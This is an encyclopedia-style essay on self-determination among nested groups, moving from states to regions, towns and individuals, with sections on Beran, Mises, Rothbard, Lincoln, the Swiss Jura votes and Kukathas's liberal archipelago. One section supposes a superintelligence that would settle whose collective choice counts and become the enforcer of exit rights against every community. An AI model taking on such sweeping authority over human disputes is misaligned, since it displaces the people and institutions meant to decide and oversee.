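# Individual exit rights as the limit of nested self-determination

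## Self-determination, groups within groups, and the right to leave

Self-determination is the claim of a group or person to decide their own political status and way of life. Colonized peoples used it to claim the right to choose independence, which helped end the overseas empires, and the two main United Nations human rights treaties now include it. Scots, Catalans, Quebecers and indigenous peoples on several continents have since made the claim against democratic states.

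A region that claims a right to self-determination usually contains towns and minorities that oppose this, and they can make the same claim against the region that it makes against the state. It is hard to see where such claims end. One long-standing answer in liberal and libertarian thought is that they end with the individual, who may leave a community of any size.

### From a state down to a person

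Suppose a state has ten million people. One million live in a northern region with its own language, and 60 percent of the region's voters choose independence. In a town of twenty thousand near the region's southern edge, most people speak the language of the rest of the state, and 80 percent of voters opposed independence. The town now asks to leave the region, on the same ground the region used against the state. Outside the town, a farming household keeps to a strict religion, teaches its children at home and wants the town to leave it alone. A nineteen-year-old daughter in the household no longer believes and wants to live somewhere else.

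These are nested groups, meaning groups that lie inside larger groups and can each claim self-determination against the one above. They produce the regress of scale, in which every group that gains self-determination contains a smaller group with the same claim. The region argued that people who share a way of life should not have to take orders from people who do not, and that argument does not depend on the group having a million members.

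Canada has twice faced the upper steps of this series. On 24 October 1995, six days before Quebec voted on sovereignty, the James Bay Crees in the north of the province held their own vote on whether to consent to inclusion in a sovereign Quebec. According to Parliament Audit's *When Quebec Tried to Leave Canada, the Crees Voted First* (2026), 96.3 percent chose to remain in Canada, and the Inuit of Nunavik, on the Arctic coast, voted the same way. Quebecers then narrowly rejected sovereignty, so the question of whose vote would prevail never had to be settled. In October 2026 Alberta voted on whether to begin a process toward separation. First Nations in the province had warned that the referendum would undermine their own right to self-determination, as First Peoples Law's *Treaty Obligations and the Alberta Referendum Vote* (2026) noted on polling day. About 76 percent of voters backed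 staying, according to the early count in ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026), so the conflict was again avoided.

The Supreme Court of Canada could have said where the series stops in its 1998 advisory opinion, *Reference re Secession of Quebec*, but it did not. The court accepted that a "people" may be only part of a state's population and called the precise meaning of the word "somewhat uncertain". It found it unnecessary to decide whether Quebecers were a people, whether such a people included the whole province or only part of it, or where the indigenous population stood. It could leave these questions open because it held that no people in Quebec's circumstances, however defined, had a right to secede unilaterally. A clear vote for secession would oblige the parties to negotiate, and the court described this as a negotiation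 between "two legitimate majorities", that of Quebec and that of Canada as a whole, to which the imaginary town would add a third.

Much of the trouble is in deciding who the "self" is. Patten (2015), in *Self-Determination for National Minorities*, distinguishes three conceptions of self-determination. On the statist conception, the self is the state, which other states must leave alone. On the democratic conception, it is the state's citizens as a body, who also need institutions through which they can shape their own affairs. On the nationalist conception, it is a people in the social and cultural sense, a group with its own national identity whose boundaries may not match those of any existing state. In the example above, a statist and a democrat would both stop at the state, while a nationalist would extend self-determination to the region and might then return the town to the state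 whose language its residents speak. Patten defends a moderate nationalism, on which a national minority should have its own democratic institutions, but autonomy within the existing state is normally enough.

Some philosophers don't require a seceding group to be a nation. On the plebiscitary theory, most prominently defended by Christopher Wellman, a majority in any part of a state may secede if both the new state and the remaining one can function. Critics object that smaller and smaller groups would then break away, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* calls the domino effect. Wellman replies that few small groups could manage a state. That may well rule out secession by a town, but it doesn't apply to an individual who wants to leave a group without running a state. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that the right to secede extended, in principle, to individuals.

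### Leaving with the land and leaving without it

The region and the daughter both want to leave, but only the region would take territory with it. Secession is the withdrawal of a group from a state or community along with territory. The region would take its land, mines and roads, as well as the 40 percent of its voters who opposed independence. Philosophers call the rest of the original state the remainder state. Exit is a person's departure from a community, leaving its territory and institutions in place. If the daughter leaves with a suitcase, her family keeps the farm, the town keeps its laws, and nobody else's citizenship changes.

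Exit therefore looks much easier to grant than secession, because nobody has to draw a border, divide a public debt, or join a new state against their will. The burden falls instead on the leaver, who has to give up her home and find another place that will accept her, while seceders stay in their own houses under a new government.

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two options for dissatisfied members of a community. They can exit, or they can use voice, which means trying to change the community from within by argument, protest or vote. The two interact, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on Hirschman to argue that a constitutional right to secede would tempt discontented minorities to avoid the hard work of democratic politics.

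An internal minority is made up of people in a self-governing group who dissent from its rules or whom those rules disadvantage. The daughter is an internal minority in her household, and the townspeople who voted for independence are an internal minority in the town. Self-determination gives the group power over such people, which is why much of the argument about minority rights is about whether they can leave.

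Whether members can leave a group depends on what counts as being able to leave. Exit is formal if no one forcibly prevents it, however much the leaver loses. To be effective, it must also be something the person knows of, can afford and can survive, and she must have somewhere to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* contrasts two views. For the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, a person is free to leave so long as nobody physically restrains her. William Galston also requires that she know of alternatives, be able to assess them, think for herself and be able to manage in another way of life.

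### What international law grants each side

Groups derive their right to self-determination from Article 1 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), under which all peoples may "freely determine their political status" and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. The same article entitles peoples to dispose of their natural wealth and resources. The companion treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, adopted the same year, opens with an identical provision, and lawyers call the two provisions common Article 1.

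The right to self-determination is narrower in practice than its wording suggests. The Supreme Court of Canada explained that a people normally exercises it internally, by pursuing its development within an existing state. External self-determination, which can mean secession, is available to colonies, to peoples under foreign domination or exploitation, and possibly to groups whose state denies them any meaningful access to government. The court found that Quebec fit none of these categories, and quoted the observation that a Quebecer had been prime minister for close to forty of the previous fifty years.

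A person also cannot use the right alone. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the Civil and Political Covenant, regards self-determination as belonging to peoples and does not hear individual complaints about it. According to *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right*, it is meant to be obvious who counts as an individual claimant, while who counts as a "people" is ambiguous and contested. The Committee still considers the collective right important. Its *General Comment 12, Article 1* (1984) called the realisation of self-determination an essential condition for individual human rights, so in the Committee's view the daughter's freedoms depend partly on some group being able to govern itself.

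The United Nations proclaimed an individual right to leave in Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), under which everyone may leave any country, including their own, and return to their own. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights made the freedom to leave binding on the states that joined. They may restrict it only by law, and only when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The Covenant's clause on natural wealth lets a people claim its resources, but Article 12 gives an emigrant no claim to a share of what she leaves behind.

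The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 27, Freedom of movement* (1999) interprets the freedom to leave a country as covering permanent emigration as well as travel, whatever the person's reasons for going. The freedom includes a right to the necessary travel documents, since a state can keep someone in without forbidding her to leave, by withholding her passport. The Committee had seen many such obstacles, including inflated passport fees, demands for supporting statements from employers or family members, and harassment such as expelling applicants' children from school. It also told governments to protect free movement against private interference, including by ensuring that no relative has the power, in law or in practice, to decide where a woman moves or lives.

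The right to leave a country comes with no matching right to enter another. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 15, The position of aliens under the Covenant* (1986) states that foreigners have no right under the Covenant to enter or live in a state's territory, and that each state decides in principle whom it will admit. The Committee allowed for exceptions where, for example, discrimination, inhuman treatment or family life is at issue, and the Universal Declaration includes a right to seek asylum from persecution. Outside such cases, a person whom every other country turns away cannot use the right to leave.

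Within one state, however, Article 12 gives everyone lawfully present the freedom to choose where to live, so the daughter may move from the farm to the capital, and the capital may not refuse her. She has this right of entry because a single authority governs both places and can hold them to the same rule. But the Committee accepted that a state could sometimes limit the freedom to settle in areas where indigenous or minority communities live, presumably because enough newcomers could outvote the community or change it beyond recognition.

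### Why the question arises for a superintelligence

A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, would meet the same difficulty if its makers instructed it to defer to people's collective choices, because it would first have to determine whose choices count. In the example, the region has voted to go, the town has voted to stay, and a vote of the whole state might well go against the region. Each would be a real collective choice. The system would choose a different group depending on which of Patten's three conceptions it adopted, and by choosing it would settle the dispute itself, with more power to impose the result than any court has. Guaranteeing exit might let the system avoid some of this decision, but it is less clear that it could avoid all of it, since the region and the town would still both want the same land. The system would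 let each group keep its own rules and make sure that every person could leave, without having to rank the region above the town or the town above the household. It would become the guarantor, meaning the authority that enforces the right of exit against every community.

There are two rival views of what such a guarantee would do. The first is that it would dissolve the regress, because if everyone can leave any group safely and has somewhere to go, nobody lives under a region, town or household unwillingly, and it matters much less which of them has authority over the others. Kukathas, the philosopher Robert Nozick and the writer Scott Alexander have each designed a society roughly like this, an archipelago of communities with different rules, any of which a person may leave.

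On the second view, universal exit destroys collective self-rule, a group's ability to make decisions that bind its members, including those who were outvoted. Say the town votes to build a flood wall and taxes everyone to pay for it. The people who voted against the wall have to pay too, and without their money it may not be built. If they can move away whenever they lose a vote, the town's decisions will bind only the people who choose to stay.

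## Does recognising ever smaller groups end with the individual?

The argument that runs from the region's claim down to the daughter's has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A group may withdraw from a larger community if its members want to.
2. The reason is that nobody should have to belong to a political community against their will, and this applies just as well to any group inside the first one.
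3. No size is privileged, so a group does not lose its claim by being small.
4. A single person is the smallest possible group.
5. Therefore a single person may withdraw from any community.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most of the dispute has been about size, but the idea that a person is a group of one is at least as doubtful, and few writers state it openly. The condition "if its members want to" is also a problem. If every member has to agree, the group's right is only the sum of its members' rights, so the argument starts with the individual and doesn't need to work down to that level. If a majority is enough, the group takes the minority into a new political community against their will, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

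The Voluntaryist's *Ropes of Sand* traces the argument to Josiah Tucker, an English clergyman who wrote in 1781 that the principle of secession has no logical stopping place before the individual. States could use the idea of government by consent against the nation, counties against the state, towns against the county, and finally citizens against the town. Tucker thought this refuted the idea, but several later writers followed the same reasoning and accepted its conclusion.

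### Spencer, Mises, Rothbard and Beran

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer defended an individual's right to leave the state in a chapter of *Social Statics* (1851), which an anarchist press later reissued as *The Right to Ignore the State* (1913). He started from a law of equal freedom, which lets people do whatever they like as long as they do not infringe the same freedom in others. Spencer argued that a citizen who gives up the state's protection and stops paying for it infringes nobody's freedom, because he is only declining to take part. He regarded government as an agent that people employ. If A and B agree to hire an agent and C dissents, they cannot fairly make C a party to the agreement, and Spencer thought the same was true for a group of thirty or three million.

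Spencer starts from the individual, so he never has to treat a person as a very small group. His citizen stops being a member of the state but stays in his house and founds no state of his own, so Spencer is defending neither exit nor secession. This creates a problem wherever a community cannot withhold a benefit from people who don't pay. A town's flood wall, for example, protects residents who ignore the town as well as those who pay for it. Spencer accepted that his principle would produce anarchy in "a thoroughly vicious community" and thought people would become fit for it only as they ceased to need government. He left the chapter out of the 1892 edition. The anarchist publisher inferred that he had changed his mind, and pointed out that he never answered his own arguments.

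In a section of his 1927 book *Liberalism*, available from the Mises Institute as *The Right of Self-Determination*, Ludwig von Mises argued that the inhabitants of any territory, even a single village, should be able to vote to leave their state and either join another or form their own. He thought this was the only effective way to prevent revolutions and wars. The right belonged to inhabitants, not nations, so the Italian Fascists could not use it to claim Italian-speaking parts of Switzerland whose people did not want to join Italy. Mises limited the right to areas large enough to administer as a unit, but only because of "compelling technical considerations". If it were possible to grant self-determination to "every individual person, it would have to be done".

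The American libertarian Murray Rothbard dropped the limit on how small a seceding group could be. In a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Breaking Away*, he noted that nobody calls it anarchy for Canada and the United States to be separate countries. He asked why the South might not then leave the United States, New York State leave the Union, New York City leave the state, and Manhattan leave the city, and continued, "Each block? Each house? Each person?" Near the end of his life, he was still applying the idea in *A Libertarian View of Nationalism, Secession, and Ethnic Enclaves*. There he proposed further division for Bosnia, where Serbs and Muslims lived in the same towns, with eastern Sarajevo going to one nation and western Sarajevo to the other. Yet in the same essay he scolded fellow libertarians for forgetting that everyone is born into a family, a language and a culture,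 and it is hard to see how a person seceding alone could keep these.

Harry Beran's 1984 article *A Liberal Theory of Secession* gave the series of ever smaller groups its most exact form. As Webb (2006) explains in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, Beran reasons that individuals govern themselves, so only their own consent can make them members of an association such as a state. Just borders therefore follow people's willingness to live together, and a majority that wants to leave should normally be free to do so.

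Beran also had an answer for people outvoted by such a majority. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn quote his example of an invented country, Wysteria, in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*. The separatists choose the area for a vote, North Wysteria, and win. Under recursive secession, any area inside North Wysteria may then vote on leaving it, and may choose to stay with the rest of Wysteria. In a later essay, which Luque (2020) examines at length in *The “Who”*, Beran let the votes continue until they reached a community that contains no smaller communities. He claimed that this maximizes the number of people who live in a political association they want.

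Stephen Harper, later prime minister of Canada, once proposed a single round of this procedure for Quebec. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn note that his draft bill would have allowed an extra referendum question asking voters whether, if Quebec separated, their own community should leave Quebec and remain in Canada. The James Bay Crees had held their own vote on much the same question in 1995.

### Lincoln's version of the series

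When Abraham Lincoln became president on 4 March 1861, seven Southern states had already declared that they were no longer in the Union. In his *First Inaugural Address*, Lincoln warned them that a minority that secedes when it loses a vote sets a precedent that its own minorities will use against it. He asked why part of the new confederacy might not secede in a year or two. He called the central idea of secession "the essence of anarchy". Because unanimity is impossible and permanent rule by a minority is unacceptable, he argued, a free people can only be governed by a majority that is restrained by constitutional limits and changes as opinion changes.

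Lincoln and Rothbard agree about the steps but disagree about whether the last one is absurd, and the series alone can't settle that. Lincoln's stronger point is that no government can work unless somebody accepts losing, but this leaves open whose majority counts. A secessionist in South Carolina could agree that minorities should yield but say that the relevant majority was South Carolina's. A better reply to him concerns the first premise, since the people of the South had never been asked as a whole. Enslaved people had no vote, and slavery was the reason for leaving, at least in the lower South, as the Libertarian Institute's *Is Secession by Referendum Libertarian?* (2017) points out in an aside otherwise unsympathetic to Lincoln's war.

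Lincoln also allowed an exception. He said that revolution would be morally justified if a majority took away a vital right that the constitution plainly granted, but he denied that this had happened.

Lincoln's argument against secession does not apply to a person who emigrates. He remarked that a husband and wife can divorce and go beyond each other's reach, whereas the North and the South would remain face to face and still have to deal with each other. An emigrant is like the divorced spouse. She leaves the majority governing the same land and everyone who stays, and she sets no precedent for rejecting its laws while living among people who obey them. A person could therefore share Lincoln's view of secession and still favour an unlimited right of exit.

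### The Jura votes

Switzerland has used a procedure close to Beran's. The Congress of Vienna gave the mainly French-speaking Jura to the mostly German-speaking canton of Bern in 1815, and after the Second World War a separatist movement grew there, strongest in the Catholic north. In 1970 Bern's voters approved a constitutional amendment that set out a sequence of votes. All seven Jura districts would vote together on forming a new canton. If the majority said yes, a district that had voted no could hold its own vote on staying with Bern. Municipalities along the new boundary could then choose between the two cantons.

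| Vote | Result | Who lost |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974, all seven districts | 36,802 for a new canton, 34,057 against | Opponents of the new canton, mostly in the south |
| March 1975, three southern districts | All three stay with Bern | Southern separatists |
| Later in 1975, municipalities on the boundary | Eight in the Moutier district join the new canton; the town of Moutier stays with Bern | Supporters of Bern in the eight, separatists in the town |
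| March 2021, town of Moutier | 2,114 for joining Jura, 1,740 against | Supporters of Bern in the town |

Voters across Switzerland approved the new canton in 1978, and it came into being on 1 January 1979 with the three northern districts and the municipalities that had joined them. The German-speaking district of Laufen first stayed with Bern, then moved to the canton of Basel-Landschaft in 1994. The village of Vellerat wanted to join Jura but had no vote in 1975 because it did not touch the new boundary, so it did not join until 1996. Moutier voted to leave Bern in 2017 by just 137 votes, but the authorities annulled the result over irregularities. The town repeated the vote in 2021 and changed canton on 1 January 2026.

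A separatist who lived in Moutier throughout won in 1974, lost twice in 1975 and won again in 2021, while a neighbour who preferred Bern had the opposite results. Each round moved the border closer to what people wanted and involved fewer voters, but the losers still made up 48 percent of those who chose a side in 1974 and 45 percent in Moutier in 2021. Beran's method could bring that share to zero only if people who agreed lived next to each other, and Moutier's supporters of Bern presumably live on the same streets as everyone else. The Swiss procedure offers them no further vote, so they can accept the result or exit by moving to a nearby Bernese village.

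Luque's main practical objection to recursive secession is that the minority may be dispersed. If 51 percent of Catalans voted for independence, the 49 percent who wanted to stay in Spain would be spread more or less evenly across Catalonia, so they would have no area of their own to take back into Spain. He adds that whether a minority counts as territorially concentrated depends on the boundary already drawn. Catalans who favour Spain live in one continuous territory with the rest of Spain and look scattered only inside a boundary that the separatists chose. Beran lets separatists choose the boundary, so they can draw an area in which their opponents will never have a local majority.

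As satire, opponents of Catalan independence invented Tabarnia, a region along the urban coast around Barcelona and Tarragona where separatists are in the minority. They demanded its right to secede from Catalonia using the separatists' own arguments about democracy and unfair taxation. According to Graíño Ferrer and Kühn, Catalan separatists accept a right to sovereignty for the Aran valley, a small Pyrenean district with its own cultural traditions. They suspect that this concession sacrifices little and protects the movement from charges of inconsistency, and they regard Barcelona as the real test. If the separatists would let Aran secede but not Barcelona, they are relying on a claim about historic peoples rather than on residents' consent alone.

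### Proposed stopping points

One way to stop the series before it reaches the individual is to reserve the right of self-determination for peoples. In *National Self-Determination* (1990), the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz gave the right to what they called encompassing groups. Such a group has a culture that covers many areas of life and shapes the people who grow up in it. Its members recognise one another as members, belong without having to achieve anything, and treat membership as an important part of who they are. The group is also too large for all its members to know one another. Margalit and Raz argued that people's wellbeing and dignity depend on how such groups fare, and that self-government can protect them.

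On this view, size matters because a group must be large enough to sustain a culture of that kind. A household is too small, and a single person plainly can't do it, so the reason for the right stops applying before the series reaches the individual. Spaniards, Catalans and the Aranese speakers among the Catalans may all qualify, however, so the nesting continues for several levels before it stops.

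Allen Buchanan stops the series earlier by denying that wanting to leave is enough. On his remedial theory, a group may secede unilaterally only as a last resort against serious injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three injustices he accepts as grounds: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and the state's persistent violation of agreements that gave the group some autonomy. A state that treats its people justly keeps its territory, however many of them want to secede. Buchanan's defenders add that the rule gives governments a reason to behave well.

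Under this theory a well-treated region has no right to secede, so the town has no precedent to follow. Critics reply that most independence movements mainly want to govern themselves, rather than to remedy an injustice. Supporters of the remedial view answer that they can still favour autonomy within the state for such groups. The daughter still needs no grievance to leave the farm, because she isn't taking any of it with her.

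Christopher Wellman's plebiscitary theory does not require a group to have a grievance, but it does require political capacity, meaning that the new state must be able to function. Wellman and his co-author Andrew Altman defined this as the ability to protect its members' human rights and respect everyone else's. They thought this requirement would prevent "hyper-balkanization", in which tiny sovereign pockets form inside existing states. Angell and Huseby (2023) argue in *Secession and Political Capacity* that it does not.

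Angell and Huseby begin with defence, the most obvious thing a tiny state lacks. Altman and Wellman themselves hold that a conquered people keeps its right to self-determination. If other people's aggression can't cancel the right, then being too weak to resist aggression can't count against having it. The remaining duties are internal. Education and health care are the most expensive of these, and a state's ability to provide them depends more on wealth than on population. Monaco provides them with a territory of about two square kilometres. Angell and Huseby imagine Jeff Bezos turning a warehouse into a state of a hundred citizens and flying them abroad for school and surgery. Poorer communities could pool their services by treaty.

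Their last case is a hermit, who need not be rich. The state she is leaving has already educated her, and she may give up her claim to health care because competent adults may refuse medical treatment. As long as others leave her alone, she can protect the rights of her state's only citizen, herself, so she passes the test. Angell and Huseby conclude that Altman and Wellman can no longer hold that a state's right to self-determination is more than the rights of its members, and that their theory turns into the consent theory they rejected.

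Angell and Huseby welcome the conclusion that even an individual may secede, on the condition that anyone who does so leaves the others at least as well off in resources per head. They also accept that peace and stability may often outweigh this right in practice. Their argument does seem to show that capacity cannot set a minimum size for a seceding group. But their hermit needs property as well as consent and good health. They assume that she already owns her hermitage and the food and water around it, and most people who want to leave a community own nothing comparable.

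### Whether a person is the next smaller group

The hermit takes land out of the state's jurisdiction, so she has seceded on a very small scale, whereas the daughter takes none. The regress argument, if it works, implies that the hermit may secede. The daughter's right to leave doesn't follow from that argument alone, but it has other grounds, such as the freedom of movement in Article 12 of the Covenant.

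A person also differs from every group above her in the series because she has nobody to outvote. When a region withdraws from the state, or a town from the region, it gains the power to make decisions that bind all its members, including those who voted against them. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn find this difference in Beran's theory, where the right is based on the individual but only a group can exercise it. As long as states govern territory, people cannot each choose a state individually, so Beran has to stop at some smallest sovereign unit. That unit may be much smaller than a nation, but it still has a majority and a minority.

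Angell and Huseby answer part of this objection in a note. They define a polity as a sovereign unit with jurisdiction over a territory, and see no reason in principle why one person could not be a polity and set the rules for anyone who visits. This is coherent, but it makes the individual a ruler of land, so it works only for people who have land. For everyone else, moving from the smallest group to the individual replaces a right to govern with a right to be free of a particular government. Kukathas avoids this change by denying that groups have rights of their own.

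Leaving also doesn't cancel everything a person owes. Webb points out that a parent can't end their obligations to a child by withdrawing consent, and that a doctor's duty to a patient doesn't depend on the doctor continuing to agree to it. Consent is one liberal principle among several, so the premise that nobody should belong to a political community against their will needs at least some exceptions. The daughter may be free to leave the town at nineteen, and her parents could leave too, but the same right would not allow them to leave their younger children.

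If the step from group to individual changes the kind of right, the individual is not the last in the series of self-governing groups. Exit is better understood as a remedy for people outvoted at whatever level the series stops. A supporter of Bern in Moutier who moves across the cantonal boundary gets the canton she wants without anyone having to recognise her as a people.

### Membership without territory

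Mises thought only technical considerations kept self-determination from individuals. He had already described some of them in *Nation, State, and Economy* (1919), where he wrote that a mixed city could not have separate Czech and German police forces, each able to act only against its own nationality, and that a bilingual country could not run two railway administrations. The difficulty comes from attaching government to land, and several people have tried to separate the two.

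The Belgian botanist and economist Paul Émile de Puydt proposed the most complete separation in 1860, under the name panarchy. People would choose their government without having to move, much as neighbours may belong to different churches. The Libertarian Institute recommends panarchy for the minority outvoted in a secession referendum, because one person could in effect secede while the people next door did not. Someone who seceded this way would also avoid the usual hardships of leaving, since she would keep her home. But neighbours under different governments would still need a way to settle disputes with each other, and their governments would have to agree on one.

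Karl Renner, an Austrian social democrat who later became his country's president, wanted to divide only part of government by nationality. In 1899 he was looking for a way to hold together the Habsburg Empire, whose nationalities were too intermixed to be separated by borders. Under his personal principle, each citizen would declare a nationality, as people declared a religion, and join a national association wherever they lived. These associations would run schools and cultural affairs, while the territorial state would keep matters such as defence and the economy. The empire would therefore still need only one police force and one railway system.

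Estonia put a similar idea into law in 1925. The law covered Germans, Russians, Swedes and any other minority of at least 3,000 people. Members could choose to enrol on a national register and could later withdraw. If enough of them enrolled, they could elect a cultural council, which ran schools and could tax its members. The Germans set up a council in 1925 and the Jews in 1926. The Russians and Swedes lived in more compact areas and relied on ordinary local government. The councils lasted until the Soviet takeover in 1940.

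Estonia's law shows that Mises was partly right to call the obstacle technical, since people on the same street belonged to different self-governing bodies. This worked for services that a body can provide to each person separately, such as schooling. It offered no way to have separate railways, and it would not help with the town's flood wall, which protects everyone behind it or nobody. The law also stopped short of self-determination for the individual. Although the bodies were not tied to territory, the legislators still set a minimum size for them. A German Estonian could join or leave the German register, but she could not found a cultural council of her own, and neither could a minority of 2,000.

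### Who votes on who the voters are

The regress of scale is easy to confuse with another apparently endless regress, which political theorists call the boundary problem or the demos problem, from the Greek word for a people. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are. Even if everyone agrees to settle the region's future by a vote, for example, they still have to decide whether only the region votes or the whole state does. If they put that question to a vote, they first have to decide who takes part in that vote, and so on.

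The regress of scale runs through smaller and smaller groups, and a stopping point such as Buchanan's can end it. The boundary problem, of whose votes should count, arises at a single level and would exist even if no group contained a smaller one that wanted to leave. The choice of boundary can reverse the outcome. Luque imagines that 51 percent of Catalans favour independence while 90 percent of people in Spain as a whole oppose it. Each side has a majority, and nobody can say which one matters without having already chosen the boundary.

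Beran thought his repeated votes also solved this problem, because the boundaries would result from the voting instead of being fixed beforehand. Luque replies that somebody still has to choose the area for the first vote, and that if the losing voters are scattered, no second vote will ever correct that choice. The principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it doesn't help much either. The secession of a rich region affects the rest of the state and probably its neighbours, so this principle could extend the vote well beyond the people who want to leave. Luque concludes that a wish to secede obliges a state to address the reasons behind it, but gives no right to leave unilaterally. He accepts that his argument also undermines the borders of existing states, which nobody chose democratically.

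Martí (2021), in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Secession and the Demos Problem*, distinguishes two kinds of dispute. In the first, people agree on which political community should decide but disagree about who counts as a member, for instance whether long-term foreign residents can vote. In the second, they disagree about which community is sovereign, as Catalonia and Spain do. Martí thinks no argument can decisively settle the second kind. He proposes that the parties try to build a consensus and, if they fail, find a procedure for deciding under disagreement.

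In the Jura cantonal question, the Swiss nearly agreed on procedure. Bern's voters approved the sequence of votes before anyone knew the results, the Jura voted for a new canton, and Switzerland as a whole then approved it. The Swiss never had to establish which of these groups was the real people, because all three had voted yes.

Unlike secession, exit avoids the boundary problem. When the daughter decides whether to leave, there is no dispute about who gets to vote, because the decision is hers alone. But the town she leaves still has to decide who may vote on its laws, and the place she moves to has to decide whether newcomers may vote there.

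## Kukathas's liberal archipelago

Chandran Kukathas defends the individual's right to leave without arguing through a series of ever smaller groups. He first set out the theory in *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and expanded it into a book, *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He thinks that in a society whose members disagree about values, political philosophers should begin by asking who should have authority over whom, and how much, rather than which values a state should promote, as most of them do.

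### From conscience to the right to leave

Kukathas starts from liberty of conscience, a person's freedom to live as she believes she ought to. He knows that people often ignore their consciences, but he regards conscience as "what we think should guide us" (quoted in *The Inviolable Conscience*, Mises Review, 2005). Acting against it causes anguish, and some people have preferred death to doing so. Kukathas concludes that nobody should force anyone to act against conscience.

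He extends this protection to people whose consciences are mistaken. *The Inviolable Conscience* objects, citing Thomas Aquinas, that someone who follows a mistaken conscience also does wrong, unless she could not have known better. But even if she does wrong, it doesn't follow that anyone else may stop her by force. The objection is stronger when her conscience tells her to harm somebody, because that person's interests are also at stake.

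Most people can't follow their consciences on their own. A believer may need a congregation, a marriage within the faith and neighbours who keep the same holy days, so liberty of conscience requires freedom of association. Policy's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003) notes that this freedom is useful even to people who don't care about freedom, since it lets them live together by their beliefs, chosen or not. But a person who may not leave a group is its captive, so freedom to associate must include freedom to dissociate. Kukathas calls this the individual's "only fundamental right" (quoted in Fagan 2006, *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*). In his view, any other right either derives from it or comes from the community.

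For Kukathas, a community's authority over its members comes from their acquiescence, meaning that they go along with its rules. In *Multiculturalism as Fairness* (1997), he wrote that groups will be robust and independent to the extent that their members recognise the authority of leaders or institutions. Acquiescence is a weaker condition than the consent Beran required, because a person can acquiesce without ever considering an alternative. Kukathas imagines a woman called Fatima, whose role in her village is to be a wife and mother. As Baccarini and Perhat (2021) recount in *Living According to Conscience*, she accepts this role and doesn't want to live anywhere else, though she may not know that she could. Kukathas considers her free because she hasn't rejected her life and nobody would stop her if she did.

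A community whose members acquiesce may therefore be thoroughly illiberal. It may confine women to the home, abolish private property or punish dissent with expulsion, and outsiders may not reform it by force. In 1992 Kukathas limited this authority by prohibiting slavery and physical coercion. In the example of the farming household, the parents could raise their daughter in their religion and keep other ideas from her. They could not hold her if she decided to leave, though they would not have to help her go.

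Young children are the hardest case for this view, since they can't leave and it makes little sense to say that they acquiesce. Kukathas concedes that parents in the society he proposes could subject children to genital mutilation or ritual scarring, and that many vulnerable people would remain "at the mercy of their groups". He accepts this because he distrusts any state that claims authority to decide what is right for people with different moral standards. The reviewer in Policy, who is otherwise sympathetic, would let the state remove a child whose parents fail to provide minimal care. That seems the better view, because a right to leave can't protect children who are too young to use it.

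### The fisherman in Kelantan

Kukathas's main opponent is the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, who also wants liberals to accommodate minority cultures but for a different reason. Kymlicka values autonomy, meaning people's freedom to assess and revise their aims in life. He thinks a culture is valuable because it gives its members options and makes those options meaningful. He therefore supports external protections, which shield a minority from the majority's decisions, and rejects internal restrictions, which stop members from questioning their own traditions. A group that denies girls an education, for example, imposes an internal restriction.

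Kukathas replies with the example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, a state in north-eastern peninsular Malaysia. The man knows little of the world beyond his locality and may have little ability to evaluate his beliefs. But he is physically comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas thinks such a life is worth living even though the man has never examined it. Kukathas even suggests that the fisherman may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his view of the world.

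The fisherman has a conscience even if he has little autonomy, since he believes he ought to live as a Muslim and would suffer if forced to stop. A government that protects conscience can therefore leave him as he is, while one that promotes autonomy has a reason to change him. Kukathas adds that autonomy matters less than its admirers suppose, even in their own lives, because many of the activities people cherish most began by accident or on a whim.

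The example works against the view that an unexamined life can't be a good one. It shows much less about the fisherman's son, if the son has doubts. The father's interest in avoiding challenges to his faith gives him a reason not to read certain books, but not obviously a reason to keep them from someone else. Baccarini and Perhat make a similar complaint about Fatima, whose contentment makes her an unusually easy case.

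The fisherman's case also helps explain why Kukathas asks only for formal exit. To make exit effective for every child in the village, someone would have to ensure that they learned about other ways of life and acquired skills they could use elsewhere. If the villagers thought such an education wrong, an outside authority would have to impose it on them. Securing exit this way would sacrifice the liberty of conscience that the right is supposed to protect.

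He also denies that a costly choice is unfree. "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom", he writes. An employer who raises a worker's wages makes it more expensive for her to quit, but nobody would say the employer had taken away her freedom. The cases differ, though, because the employer makes staying more attractive, whereas a community that teaches its girls no trade makes leaving worse. Susan Moller Okin, William Galston, and Baccarini and Perhat all argue, in different ways, that a right to leave requires more than the absence of force.

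### Many authorities and none supreme

Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of "competing and overlapping jurisdictions". The islands are communities, and the sea around them is mutual toleration. No single authority created or controls this society of societies. Political theorists more often picture a free society as a hierarchy, in which the state decides how much authority towns, churches and families may have.

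The fisherman might answer to his family, the elders of his village, a mosque, the government of Kelantan and the government of Malaysia. Kukathas holds that each has whatever authority the people under it acquiesce in, and that none has a general right to set the limits of the rest. On the usual view, the government of Malaysia, or the country's constitution, determines what the others may do. The metaphor of islands is slightly misleading because islands don't overlap. The farmer's daughter belongs to a household, a congregation and a town at the same time, and she could leave the congregation and stay in the town.

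Kukathas has some sympathy for anarchism, but he allows a government to uphold a framework of law within which people and groups can live peacefully. According to *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* (2006), Fagan's review of the book, Kukathas wants political authority to be indifferent to what makes a life good, and to tolerate communities only while they do not impede members from leaving. It is less clear who would act against a community that did.

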